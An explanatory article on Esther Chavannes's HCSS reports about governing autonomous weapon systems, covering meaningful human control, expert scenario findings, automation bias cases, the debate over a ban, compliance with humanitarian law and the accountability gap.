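# Esther Chavannes on regulating autonomous weapons: human control, a ban and the UN talks

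## Chavannes's reports and the debate they entered

Esther Chavannes is a former strategic analyst at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, where she worked on the ethics and regulation of military autonomy. The most disputed technology in that field is the autonomous weapon system (AWS), a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and disagree over whether to prohibit them, regulate them, or rely on the existing laws of war.

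Chavannes set out her views mainly in two reports. *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019) examined the ethics of armed and unarmed robots and autonomous systems across the armed forces. *Governing autonomous weapon systems*, written with Klonowska and Sweijs and published a few months later, addressed the narrower question of how states should govern the weapons. In both, she and her co-authors expect armed forces to keep adopting autonomy and want human control at every stage of a system's life. In the second, they put better use of existing law ahead of new rules.

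### Who paid for the reports, and who was meant to read them

The first report appeared in September 2019 as part of a larger HCSS project on military robotics, which the Netherlands Ministry of Defence commissioned and financed. Under its disclaimer, the authors alone are responsible for the content, which carries no endorsement from the ministry. The recommendations are addressed to the ministry and the Royal Netherlands Army. HCSS's outside reviewers included a former Dutch chief of defence and a serving lieutenant colonel, but also Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University London, who has questioned whether meaningful human control over autonomous weapons is possible.

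Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal worked from a literature review and one expert session, which HCSS hosted on 13 June 2019. The participants came from the ministry, the army, the Dutch research organisation TNO, universities, non-governmental organisations and companies. They split into four groups, which each worked through the same four fictional scenarios. Such a session is good for finding problems missing from the academic literature, but it cannot show how common a view is.

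Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal borrowed the structure of their report from the International Committee of the Red Cross. The committee had concluded from opinion polls in over fifty countries that people's main ethical worries about autonomous weapons were the loss of human agency in decisions to use force, the loss of human dignity, and the erosion of moral responsibility. Their report gave each of these worries a chapter and extended the questions to unarmed systems.

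The second report has no date on its cover, only a 2020 copyright line at the back. HCSS, in *New paper* (2020), announced it on 3 February 2020, which fits a bibliography that includes an article from 2 January. The PROGRESS framework agreement, commissioned by the Dutch ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence, funded the report, and a disclaimer again rules out their endorsement. Chavannes and colleagues wrote for policymakers in those two ministries and in Economic Affairs, and for their counterparts in like-minded governments.

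Chavannes and her co-authors first collected proposals from the literature and sorted them into three groups: general frameworks for control and accountability, legal measures, and technical fixes. They then laid these out along the life of a weapon, from production to use, to look for gaps. About twenty legal, military, political and technology experts discussed the results at a workshop in late 2019. The co-authors drew five "insights" from that discussion and ten recommendations from the whole exercise. The insights are their interpretation of the workshop. The participants did not sign them as a statement, so a sentence in the report that sounds like the consensus of twenty experts may not be one.

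Only the first report, from 2019, was republished. Rademaker, Arkhipov-Goyal and colleagues (2021) collected the five papers of the Defence-funded project in *Robotic and Autonomous Systems in a Military Context* in January 2021. The 2019 report is the second chapter, with the same two authors and the same sequence of topics. *Governing autonomous weapon systems* is not among the five. The volume's chapter on regulation is a different text, which Klijn, Okano-Heijmans and Torossian first published separately as *Managing RAS*, so its arguments should not be credited to Chavannes.

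### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal distinguish AWS from the much wider class of robotic and autonomous systems (RAS). They use RAS to mean military systems with any degree of autonomy and any purpose, including carrying supplies, scouting, relaying messages and delivering weapons. AWS are therefore a subset of RAS, most of which are not weapons.

The 2019 report takes its definition of an AWS from the US Department of Defense, which includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. Other definitions are stricter, and some also require a capacity to learn or a degree of unpredictability. The summary that opens the 2021 volume defines *lethal* autonomous weapons as only those whose attack no human can stop after launch. A defensive system that fires by itself while an officer watches and can override it therefore meets the 2019 definition but not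 the 2021 one. People who disagree about banning "autonomous weapons" may be thinking of different weapons.

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal avoided treating autonomy as a single quantity by adapting a four-part scale from a US military planning document. The scale is based on how much a person performs of the "OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing a situation, orienting oneself in it, deciding and acting.

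| Degree of autonomy | What people do | Example in the 2019 report |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | An operator controls the whole loop | RQ-11 Raven, a small remote-controlled drone |
| Semi-autonomous | An operator performs parts of the loop | Hero-400EC, a loitering munition: a person identifies the target beforehand, and the weapon guides itself after launch |
| Supervised autonomous | The system can run the whole loop; an operator watches and can intervene | Aegis, a US defensive combat system |
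| Fully autonomous | Nobody takes part in the operation, though most advanced militaries want a person at least to start and shut down the system | Machine-learning programs that defend computer networks against new malicious software |

The definition of an AWS separates the second row from the third. The Hero-400EC does not meet the definition because a person must pick its target, but Aegis does once an operator has switched it on.

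The last row is the weakest, because its example is neither a weapon nor a robot and the 2021 summary excludes pure software from RAS. The authors point to research on drone swarms in China, Russia and the United States, and say they included the category to stimulate debate about systems they expected in the near future. They do mention older, highly autonomous weapons, such as the Israeli Harpy and an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that the US Navy retired in the 1990s. They say over thirty countries have operated supervised or fully autonomous systems for decades with little ethical protest.

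The scale rests on a distinction that Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal call crucial, between a machine that operates without supervision but follows fixed rules and one that works out its own course of action by a computation its operator cannot follow. Most existing systems, arguably including Aegis, are sophisticated automation of the first kind. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal thought machines of human-level intelligence unlikely within the coming decade, and they used that forecast to direct attention away from uncontrollable robots and towards duller problems of design, training and understanding. The forecast dates from 2019 and looks much less safe now, but those problems do not depend on it.

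### The complaint about "killer robots"

The 2019 report opens by arguing that relatively extreme narratives about a total ban on "killer robots" often dominate the ethical debate and push aside the details that an army has to settle before it introduces a new system. The authors grant that many of the ethical concerns are valid, but they object to the balance of the discussion and cite a figure to support their objection.

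The report estimates that 30% of the roughly 500 RAS known to be in operation worldwide were for the use of force. Of these, 55% were defensive and 45% offensive, so about 14% of the total, or roughly 70 systems, had an offensive lethal role. Its examples of other uses include a US Navy helicopter that chose its own improvised landing zone in 2014, an American drone that refuelled itself in the air in 2015, and two unmanned ground vehicles that carried supplies when a Dutch brigade trained in Scotland in the summer of 2019.

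The 14% is a useful snapshot of 2019, but it is not the share of *autonomous* weapons. The 500 include remotely controlled machines, which would make that share smaller, but the 14% leaves out defensive systems such as Aegis, which would make it larger. According to a footnote, some systems have several purposes (a drone may both watch and strike), which can affect the percentages. The total presumably counts types of system or projects, since armed forces own far more than 500 individual machines.

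So the estimate supports the claim that public argument concentrates on a small part of military robotics. It is a much weaker objection to the position of the people making that argument. Someone who objects to letting a machine decide to kill doesn't object to a robot that carries water, and their objection would be as strong if the share were 2%.

Others at HCSS made the same complaint. Klijn and colleagues criticise politicians and non-governmental organisations for alarmist framing, and Rademaker and colleagues state that a secondary objective of the whole Defence-funded project was a more nuanced public conversation that "resisted prevailing ideas of 'killer robots'". Having this aim does not make the complaint wrong, and the project's advisory board included three people from PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that calls for stricter regulation.

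### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Chavannes and colleagues name four key principles. Distinction requires fighters to tell civilians from combatants and attack only the combatants. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Military necessity limits force to what a legitimate military aim requires. The principle of humanity, also known as the Martens Clause, holds conduct in war to the "public conscience" even where no specific rule applies.

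When the three authors wrote, no treaty prohibited or regulated AWS by name, but IHL already governed their use. The difficulty is how a machine could comply. Distinction may require judging what a person is doing, why, and how deeply that person is involved in the fighting, which even soldiers find hard in a crowded city. But the duty of precaution obliges states to choose the means of attack likely to do civilians the least harm, so if a machine proved more accurate than soldiers at some task, the law might *require* its use. The Martens Clause is so open that interpretations run, in the authors' words, from "very prohibitive to nearly redundant".

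IHL also applies before any fighting, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges the states party to it to review whether a new weapon is lawful. Chavannes and colleagues consider it clear that this duty covers AWS, but they question how well a review can work when a system that uses machine learning may behave in ways its trials did not reveal.

States hold their formal talks on these weapons in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). As Sauer explains in *Stepping back from the brink*, the convention exists to ban or restrict particular weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its members met informally on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the work since 2017. Despite its name, the GGE is a forum of states. Its mandate, Bruun writes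 in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, is to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". The CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block a result.

In early 2020, Chavannes and her co-authors said these talks had stalled. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has since described growing dissatisfaction with the CCW process, after a decade in which formal discussion took place mostly in its expert groups.

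### What Chavannes has said alone

Chavannes has published almost all her work on the subject with co-authors, and her known publications on it end with the 2021 volume. An undated profile by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), *Esther Chavannes*, lists her as a journalist at the Dutch broadcaster KRO-NCRV. On 3 May 2020 she appeared on HCSS's radio podcast *De Strateeg* with Lieutenant Colonel Martijn Hädicke, who led the army's robotics project. The episode's title was a question about whether killer robots were fact or fiction.

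Chavannes's fullest statement of her own views is an interview with the Dutch daily *Reformatorisch Dagblad*. HCSS published extracts under the headline *Gaan robots beslissen over leven en dood* ("Will robots decide over life and death"). The page is undated but describes the podcast as coming soon, so it dates from before May 2020.

When asked whether machines may decide to kill, Chavannes called the question difficult and described a choice between two moral starting points. One is that only people should ever make such a decision. The other is that reducing deaths matters most, whoever or whatever carries out the mission. She thought that leaving the decision to a weapon can be responsible as long as the weapon acts predictably within ethical limits and international law, but she doubted that any weapon could do so in practice. She pointed out that Western powers already struggle to tell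 a hospital from a building that terrorist fighters use as a base, and she did not expect well-functioning autonomous weapons for the time being. She considered a Dutch citizen far more likely to suffer a power cut or a hacked bank than an attack by such a weapon.

She called the vagueness of the laws of war both a curse and a blessing. It lets states that want to ignore the rules easily invent a justification, such as military necessity, but it also lets the rules apply to any new weapon. She was stricter about supervision than the conditional yes might suggest. In her view, an operator need not follow every step a system takes, but must understand what it will do within limits set beforehand. She said human control is already lost if a person only gets to press a button in the last stage before an attack.

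## What meaningful human control requires

Chavannes remarked that control is already lost if a person only presses the last button. The usual standard for sufficient control is meaningful human control (MHC), which requires people to keep real, not nominal, control over the use of force. The term has no agreed definition. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal put much of the blame on governments, which interpret it to suit their own needs and sometimes benefit from its vagueness.

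The 2019 report repeats some basic conditions proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. People must make conscious decisions and have time to judge and intervene. They need accurate information about the weapon, its surroundings and the result they want. The weapon must be predictable and reliable, and someone must be accountable for how it works. But these conditions don't specify who should control what. Many people in an armed force share control over an attack, so Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal think it is a mistake to consider only the operator's control.

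### Three ways of locating control

They look first at the life cycle of a system, which they divide into five stages. During design, future operators help set the requirements and shape the interface. During manufacturing, which armed forces often outsource, the customer has to check the contractor's work and the factory settings. Through testing, users should learn to predict how the system will respond. In operation, commanders keep its use within the law and monitor every change, even routine maintenance. Decommissioning matters because an army may sell the equipment, and the risks with it, to somebody else.

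The authors also divide the machine into sub-systems, since one function may run by itself while another needs an operator. Finally, they follow a single decision through the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop and ask which steps a person performs.

Their example is a drone. Its sub-systems include flight controls, collision avoidance, engine monitoring, sensors, mission management and a payload, which on an armed drone includes the weapon. Suppose it flies to an area, finds a vehicle and attacks it. Releasing the weapon is a decision to use force, and it can't be undone. The autopilot doesn't make such a decision by holding a course, even though a mistake there may destroy the drone or even injure someone below.

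In the OODA loop, the drone observes when it collects images and orients itself when it combines them and classifies the vehicle. Choosing to attack is the "decide" step, and firing is the "act" step. A person takes the "decide" step on a semi-autonomous drone, but can only override it on a supervised one. Over the life cycle, the main requirement for the autopilot is proof that it flies safely. The weapon raises harder questions, such as whether its software confuses a tractor with a tank and whether the operator would notice.

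Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal therefore want armed forces to speed up the less controversial functions and concentrate human control on the payload and the "decide" step. They recommend that before deploying a system, the Dutch army should settle who controls which functions, where and how, and who is responsible for starting, using and shutting it down. They also recommend that the army automate selectively, choosing functions that bring a military benefit without major ethical concerns, such as movement and sensor control.

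This works well for a supply robot. It works less well for an armed drone, because navigation determines which people come into view and the sensors supply the picture on which someone bases a decision. The report recognises the second problem and concludes that nobody can confidently claim meaningful control at the "decide" stage unless people also kept control during design and testing and within the sub-systems. An officer who approves a strike on a "tank" relies on whoever trained and tested the software that identified it as one. Yet the report's summary lists computer vision among the functions that an army might automate without major ethical concern, which may be true of pointing a camera but surely isn't true of recognising a target.

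### Oversight and the kill switch

The popular alternative is a "kill switch", on the view that people have meaningful control as long as an operator can accept or change what the machine proposes. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal attribute this view to a habit of treating every technology as a tool at its user's disposal. In practice, whether a late intervention works depends on the machine's speed, the operator's information, and the delay before the system responds. Operators also have an incentive not to intervene, since they may face prosecution if they intervene and make things worse, but can blame the machine if they do nothing.

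Oversight requires more than a switch because someone has to watch the system as it works, but that person may have had no part in deciding what it does. Chavannes and colleagues warn that supposed control can become mere oversight because people overlook inconsistencies and favour information that confirms what they expect. Neither report defines the boundary between control and oversight, and both sometimes join the two words with "and/or". The most useful reading is that people in control shape what a weapon will do, while overseers can only react to it.

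### Four fictional missions

The experts at the June 2019 session had to apply such ideas to their four fictional scenarios. The most divisive scenario involved a small Russian ground robot that hunts a terrorist leader in uncharted caves in Syria. The commander can send the robot or risk his soldiers. The robot fires when it recognises the leader's face, and nobody can reach it by radio once it is in the caves. Its software keeps learning and has proved 99.95% accurate, but only in safe test conditions. The manufacturer's engineer is pressing for its use because the company wants combat data.

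Some participants would have sent the robot, and others thought it was bound to fail. Most were in between. They thought it was probably the most effective and least risky option, but worried that it could not recognise a surrender or a human shield. Participants also disagreed about whether programming a machine is enough human control. One group would have accepted civilian deaths as a side effect of killing such an important target, but did not say how many.

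Participants saw the 0.05% error rate as a major problem. In an illustration that is not from the 2019 report, scanning 200 bystanders would give about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰) of at least one false match if every error were a false match and errors were independent. The chance would be zero if every error were a failure to recognise the leader. The commander would therefore need to know the rate of false matches in a dark cave, where bad light could spoil many scans at once.

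In the second case, the Dutch air force plans a one-day test of an armed autonomous drone over a bombing range on the island of Vlieland. The drone may fire only at a target with a unique shape and pattern. If the test succeeds, the government can finish its legislation and deploy the drones. The United States wants this, and so does a manufacturer hoping for a €2.5 billion sale. The experts thought one controlled exercise could not show how the drone would behave in combat. They wanted new tests after every software update. If testing remained limited, they would allow only missions very similar to those already tested.

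In the third case, exhausted Dutch soldiers at a camp in the Central African Republic expect an attack. Danish ground robots with lethal lasers could guard the camp in their place. No civilians are nearby, but the Dutch staff don't know what makes the robots fire. All the groups rejected the robots as described, but they disagreed about how much knowledge would be enough. Some wanted years of joint training, while others would have trusted an ally's test reports and rules of engagement. Many preferred a semi-autonomous swarm with soldiers responding to any threat.

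The groups had the least trouble with the last case. NATO troops defend the city of Narva with anti-aircraft guns that fire automatically at aircraft crossing the border from Russia, and NATO has told the Russian command about this. The groups broadly agreed to use the guns, and one said it would be unethical not to. They still worried about hitting civilian aircraft and about escalation, and one group wanted the system to mark an aircraft as a warning before firing.

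The results fit the life-cycle approach better than a rule that a person must approve every shot. The machine decides alone in both the third and fourth cases, but the experts rejected it when its users did not know what would trigger it and accepted it when even the enemy knew. The cases also differ in other ways, including the targets and the number of lives at stake, so comparing them doesn't show how much this understanding mattered. Familiarity may also have made the guns in the Narva case easier to accept. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal report that the groups hardly discussed ethics in that case and kept comparing the guns to existing systems such as Aegis and Patriot, both of which appear in the report's examples of fatal mistakes.

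### Bias, speed and changing software

In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship fighting Iranian forces in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian passenger jet. The authors say the ship's Aegis system misidentified the airliner as a fighter because of a wrongly preselected setting, and the crew failed to challenge the identification in the little time they had. They present the case as an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output and ignore evidence against it. Complacency is a related problem in which operators stop monitoring a system properly because they assume it is reliable.

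A different failure occurred when a US Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American fighter jet over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal say the operators had too little training and did not know the interface well enough to stop the system from firing at allied aircraft. The operators therefore could not use their power to intervene, whereas the people at the "decide" step on the Vincennes made the wrong decision.

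Speed makes both problems worse. Advanced armed forces expect OODA loops to shrink to fractions of a second, which leaves people time for quick, automatic reactions but not careful judgment. The software may also be opaque, because nobody can easily trace how a neural network reached its answer. The authors admit that operators cannot be expected to understand the details of a system like the F-35 fighter, which has 24 million lines of code. They suggest giving operators simplified diagrams of the main steps, much as a driver understands a car's warning lights but not its engine.

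Even if users understand a system well at first, software that learns from its surroundings may gradually change in ways they don't know about, and an update can change it suddenly. The authors give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, which airlines grounded in 2019 after two crashes. Boeing had added an automated system to compensate for a new engine position, but the manual did not explain the changes sufficiently, and the pilots had almost no time to override the system when it malfunctioned.

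The life-cycle approach addresses some of these objections. The report recommends new manuals and retraining after major updates, which would deal directly with the Boeing problem, and better training and interfaces might have helped the Patriot crews. Realistic tests can reveal when operators trust a machine too much. But earlier control does not give anyone more time at the moment of attack. It replaces a judgment about a particular target with a judgment about a type of situation, which can be no better than the forecast it relies on. And if a weapon keeps learning after its last test, the results may no longer describe how it behaves.

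### Whether such control is possible

Elke Schwarz, an outside reviewer of the 2019 report, had already drawn a harsher conclusion from much the same evidence. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, published on the ICRC's blog in August 2018, she doubts for three reasons that people can keep the control a morally meaningful decision requires. People working with computers fall back on automatic reasoning, which suppresses doubt. Artificial intelligence (AI) cannot take account of what nobody has turned into data, which is a serious weakness in something as fluid as war. And the main attraction of these weapons is their speed, which removes the time to intervene.

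Schwarz grants that training and experience might partly overcome the first problem, and that MHC can be a valuable concept in lawmaking. But she objects that a legal definition could be satisfied while moral agency disappears. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal cite her repeatedly and accept most of her premises, but they treat the limits as problems for designers, trainers and commanders to manage. Their main disagreement with her is whether a decision made in advance can count as a moral decision about the person the weapon later kills.

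Wood (2026) argues that decisions made before launch can be enough for control, even over a weapon that nobody can guide or stop afterwards. His example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving. The commander can also choose which sensors must agree before it fires. Wood compares this to throwing a grenade, which cannot distinguish between people, so the soldier has to judge the place and moment beforehand.

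For Wood, a system is under control if it extends its user's will. By this test, an AI program that recommends targets to a person may be less under control than a fully autonomous weapon, because people who defer to its advice hand over their judgment even though they formally approve every strike. This is a good reply to anyone who equates control with a person authorizing each strike, but a weaker reply to Schwarz, since the commander still makes no judgment about the particular people inside the tank. Wood also assumes that users act in good faith and know the weapon's limits, and he excludes weapons that learn in the field, which is enough to rule out the cave robot.

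In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) tries to make the concept usable for any autonomous system, drawing on defence, driving and healthcare. He adopts two conditions from earlier philosophical work. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand it, be able to act, and accept moral responsibility for what it does. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to human reasons. He builds these conditions into a framework that includes everyone with influence over the technology, from the user and a remote supervisor to designers, regulators and society at large.

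This is close to the 2019 life cycle, with a clearer account of what each person must be able to do, but it does not specify how much control is enough. The two recent authors, Wood and Calvert, disagree on important points. Wood rejects tracking as a general requirement because a thermostat is under its owner's control without responding to anyone's moral reasons. Calvert counts a machine's own learning among the ways to improve control. Wood rules out such learning for weapons in the field, and Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal see it as a threat.

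### From a disputed phrase to a system of control

Chavannes, Klonowska and Sweijs took a more practical view of the dispute in early 2020. They compared what four organisations, including the ICRC and NATO, had written about MHC and found three common elements. First, the system should be predictable, present its output clearly, and allow people to intervene or call off an attack. Second, users should understand the system, for example what kinds of object it will identify as targets. Third, they should have situational awareness, meaning that they know the target area and how the weapon will interact with it.

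All three describe the relationship between a person and a machine, and the co-authors doubted that they would hold up under automation bias and the pace of combat. They also saw that governments had very different ideas of MHC and that talks built around it had stalled, so they asked whether it was the most effective frame for regulation, or should be the only one. Chavannes and colleagues still argue that states need control and accountability from policy and development through to use and afterwards, whether or not they use the term. Wood notes that the UN expert group has since adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which keeps most of the original idea.

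Chavannes and her co-authors discuss one alternative at most length, the "system of control" that Australia presented to the UN group in March 2019. It has eight phases, from the legal and policy framework to the final use of force, with controls at each one. Australia argued that "human control" was not a useful basis for discussion without a common understanding of the term, because the term left out the many practical controls that armed forces already use. Chavannes and her co-authors thought the system could serve as a model for states, which could adapt the controls to each weapon, assign each task to someone, and feed lessons back into earlier phases.

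They list no drawbacks, but the 2019 report does. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal found the Australian system very useful for identifying who should answer for what, but thought it too early to conclude that it would solve the problem of responsibility. They questioned whether states would be willing and able to control private manufacturers so closely, and asked what would have to change once weapons learn for themselves. Australia's definition of control is also open to objection because it refers to the processes by which a state achieves its intended military effect within its legal obligations and policy, but does not mention human judgment. A state could follow all eight phases and still field a weapon whose operator understands its targets no better than the crew of the Vincennes understood theirs.

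## A ban or better use of existing law

Chavannes, Klonowska and Sweijs wanted a way to govern autonomous weapons that did not require states to agree first on what human control means. One option was a pre-emptive ban, a treaty prohibiting the weapons before they are widely used. They thought it more feasible to improve existing legal regimes. Their argument, which is spread across the report, has four premises.

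| Premise | Kind | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AWS are already subject to law | Legal | The co-authors' survey of the law, and many workshop participants |
| The technology is too unsettled for precise new rules | Practical | The co-authors' own assessment |
| Major powers will resist a treaty | Practical | The co-authors' reading of states' interests |
| A ban might exclude weapons that later prove more accurate than people | Moral | Other writers, whose view the co-authors report |

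The workshop took place at HCSS on 2 December 2019, with participants from ministries, armed forces, non-governmental organisations, industry and research institutions. In mixed groups, they discussed whether a draft of the co-authors' survey had missed any solutions and which looked most feasible. Many participants thought the relevant legal frameworks already existed and only needed clarifying. Chavannes and colleagues reported this under the heading "Existing regulation suffices but requires tailored application", but did not say how many participants agreed or who did not. Their agreement is not fully independent support, because the groups worked from the co-authors' draft.

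Hardly anyone disputes that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but there is disagreement over whether that law is adequate. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that existing rules already prohibit some of these weapons altogether, but it still wants a new treaty.

The co-authors argue that nobody yet knows what AWS will be able to do, which leaves definitions unclear and makes precise laws harder to write. But clarifying existing law has the same problem, because a government can't explain how the rules apply to AWS without deciding which weapons it means. A definition can also describe what a weapon does without specifying its technology. The ICRC, for example, defines AWS as weapons that apply force when sensor readings match a general target profile, which covers both an old-fashioned landmine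 and a drone with machine learning.

The political premise has held up best. In early 2020 the co-authors wrote that the United States, France, the United Kingdom and China were investing in the technology and were reluctant to regulate its production. China said it supported a ban on use but refused to limit research and development. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened an agreement at the UN talks in November 2026. The agreement left open whether any future measures would be binding.

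### The case for a ban

Chavannes and colleagues concede a lot to supporters of a ban. They write that a ban could resolve the problem of public conscience under the Martens Clause, the lack of accountability, and the danger that AWS make it easier to start or escalate a war. These are most of the problems they identify in existing regimes.

Human Rights Watch (2021), writing with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, made a full case for new law. At a UN meeting that autumn, most of the states that gave a view wanted a binding instrument, while others, most notably India, Russia and the United States, thought existing law was sufficient. Human Rights Watch treats this disagreement as evidence that the law is dangerously unclear, since one state may field a weapon that another considers illegal. Chavannes and colleagues also think the law needs clarifying. But they recommend that each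 government publish its own guidelines, which may record the disagreement without resolving it.

Existing law also has a limited reach. IHL mainly regulates the use of weapons and applies only in armed conflict, so perfect compliance would not stop an arms race in AWS, and police could use them outside its scope. An Article 36 review begins during development, but the reviewers only ask whether using the weapon would be unlawful.

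Human Rights Watch offers blinding lasers as a precedent. States disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited these weapons, and settled the matter in 1995 with a pre-emptive ban. The precedent shows that lawmakers need not wait for a technology to mature. The comparison is limited, though, because a blinding laser is one kind of weapon with one cruel effect, while designers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and armed forces value it highly. Sauer, who favours a binding duty to keep meaningful human control, accepts that this military value makes regulation difficult. He still considers regulation feasible and imperative because, in his view, the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits. Sauer also has a stake in the debate, since he belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of the founders of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

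Because major powers resist a treaty, Human Rights Watch proposes negotiating one without them. Governments concluded treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the UN's consensus procedure. In 2017 they adopted a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands voting against. Human Rights Watch argues that such treaties influence even states that don't join, and notes that the United States had launched only one cluster-munition strike since the 2008 treaty. The nuclear treaty is a less encouraging precedent because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. An AWS treaty without the main producers could stigmatise the weapons and restrain smaller armies, but those armies would still fear that a powerful opponent might use AWS against them.

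Advocates also now propose a narrower ban than the "total ban" that Chavannes and colleagues assessed. Human Rights Watch would prohibit weapons that inherently select and engage targets without meaningful human control, along with any AWS that target people, and would regulate the rest. *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an essay from 2024, makes the same division. Under such a treaty, a navy could probably keep its automatic missile defences, so the military objections to a total ban are much weaker against this proposal. But negotiators would have to agree on what meaningful human control is, a dispute Chavannes and her co-authors were trying to avoid.

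### Whether fewer deaths would be enough

The moral premise is that machines may one day make better targeting decisions than people, so a ban could lead to more deaths. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal had already tested this idea in 2019 with a hypothetical military robot that reduces civilian deaths from twenty to ten. They set out two positions without choosing between them. One is that ten people died through the use of a machine, which is contrary to human dignity. The other is that the machine made the situation more dignified, because ten more people survived and the attacker complied better with IHL.

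The case is useful because it assumes the machine has an advantage. Someone who objects to machines killing people can accept every number in it and still object. Human Rights Watch relies here on the scholar Peter Asaro, who argues that dignity depends on how a decision to kill is made and who makes it, as well as on the result. On this view, whoever kills must recognise the target as a human being, understand what the loss of a life means, and conclude on reflection that the killing is justified, and greater accuracy does not bring a machine closer to doing this.

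So the moral premise is convincing only to people who judge weapons by the harm they cause. People who hold the dignity view must accept the loss of ten lives in this case. Human Rights Watch does not directly face this choice between dignity and saving lives, because it argues mainly that machines would be worse than people at telling civilians from fighters.

Even someone who only counts deaths has to look beyond a single attack. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal report the worry that governments will use force more readily when their own soldiers are safe. If each operation killed ten civilians instead of twenty, but a government ordered three times as many operations, civilian deaths would rise by half. Visible robots might also alienate the local population and make a lasting peace harder to reach. But a machine doesn't get tired or angry, and a remote operator under less stress may have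 more time to think. The 2019 report has no figures for any of these effects, so this hypothetical example can't show which policy would save more lives.

A narrower ban would reduce the conflict. If a treaty banned only AWS that target people, armed forces could still use accurate AWS against missiles or radars.

### Whether the weapons can comply

In 2019, the question of accuracy still concerned future weapons. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal wrote that no offensive AWS ready for deployment, even under supervision, could satisfy IHL in offensive situations. They therefore found it "relatively easy" to conclude that armed forces should not deploy any.

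They gave two main reasons. The first was that existing systems could distinguish military from civilian targets only in particular environments. The second was that proportionality involves what they call an easy problem and a hard problem. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and target that will harm civilians least, and machines may become better than people at calculating the effects of a blast or the likely number of casualties. The hard problem is deciding whether the military advantage justifies that harm at all, which requires understanding the whole campaign.

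Evidence from 2025 suggests their premise was too broad. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use AWS only against objects that are military by nature, such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians are present. A person supervises almost every system in real time. A weapon that attacks warships in an empty stretch of sea does not have to judge whether someone is a civilian. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition designed to attack radars, already fit the premise poorly in 2019.

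Their doubts seem much more justified for attacks on people or in populated areas. The ICRC insists that humans, not their weapons, must determine whether an attack is lawful. In practice, that depends on whether a commander can foresee what the weapon will strike. Foreseeing this is harder in war than in testing, because opponents hack and deceive the system and it may interact unexpectedly with other weapons.

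Military practice is moving towards these harder cases. The 2025 paper lists offensive loitering munitions and a wider range of targets among current trends, and ICRC (2026) describes looser limits on where armed forces may use AWS and against what targets. Neither text contains performance tests or evidence that an offensive AWS can lawfully pick out people in a city, and the ICRC is campaigning for a treaty. The 2019 conclusion therefore still stands for the most disputed uses, but it is no longer a reason to reject every offensive AWS.

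### The accountability gap

Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal conclude that when an AWS violates IHL, there may be no person or body directly responsible. To illustrate their legal analysis with an example that is not in their report, suppose soldiers launch a well-tested drone whose software has just been updated, and it destroys an ambulance.

A war crime generally requires someone to have acted wilfully, which means intentionally or recklessly. The authors compare a driver who commits a crime by deliberately hitting a pedestrian with one who loses control of the car and will usually just have to pay damages. The drone has no intentions, and an operator who launched it in good faith resembles the second driver. A prosecutor would have a case if the operator knew that the update had failed its tests, or if a programmer had deliberately misconfigured the software.

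The commander is hard to convict too. Under command responsibility, commanders are liable for crimes by subordinates whom they effectively controlled and failed to stop or punish. But here no subordinate has committed a crime, and if the drone acted too fast for anyone to intervene, the commander could not in practice have prevented the attack.

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation, even if no individual is found guilty. The authors worry about attribution because private contractors do so much of the work on these systems. This seems overstated in the ambulance case, because soldiers launched the drone and the armed forces are an organ of the state. It is less clear that there was a breach. If the soldiers took every feasible precaution and could not have foreseen the error, the state may argue that it broke no rule and owes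 the victims nothing.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would address this remaining case. A tort is a civil wrong for which the person responsible must pay compensation, and Crootof would apply the idea to states. In one version, a state would be strictly liable for fully autonomous lethal weapons, so it would have to pay even if nobody was at fault. Semi-autonomous and non-lethal systems would fall under the ordinary standard of negligence. The victims in the ambulance could then receive compensation without proving what anyone intended.

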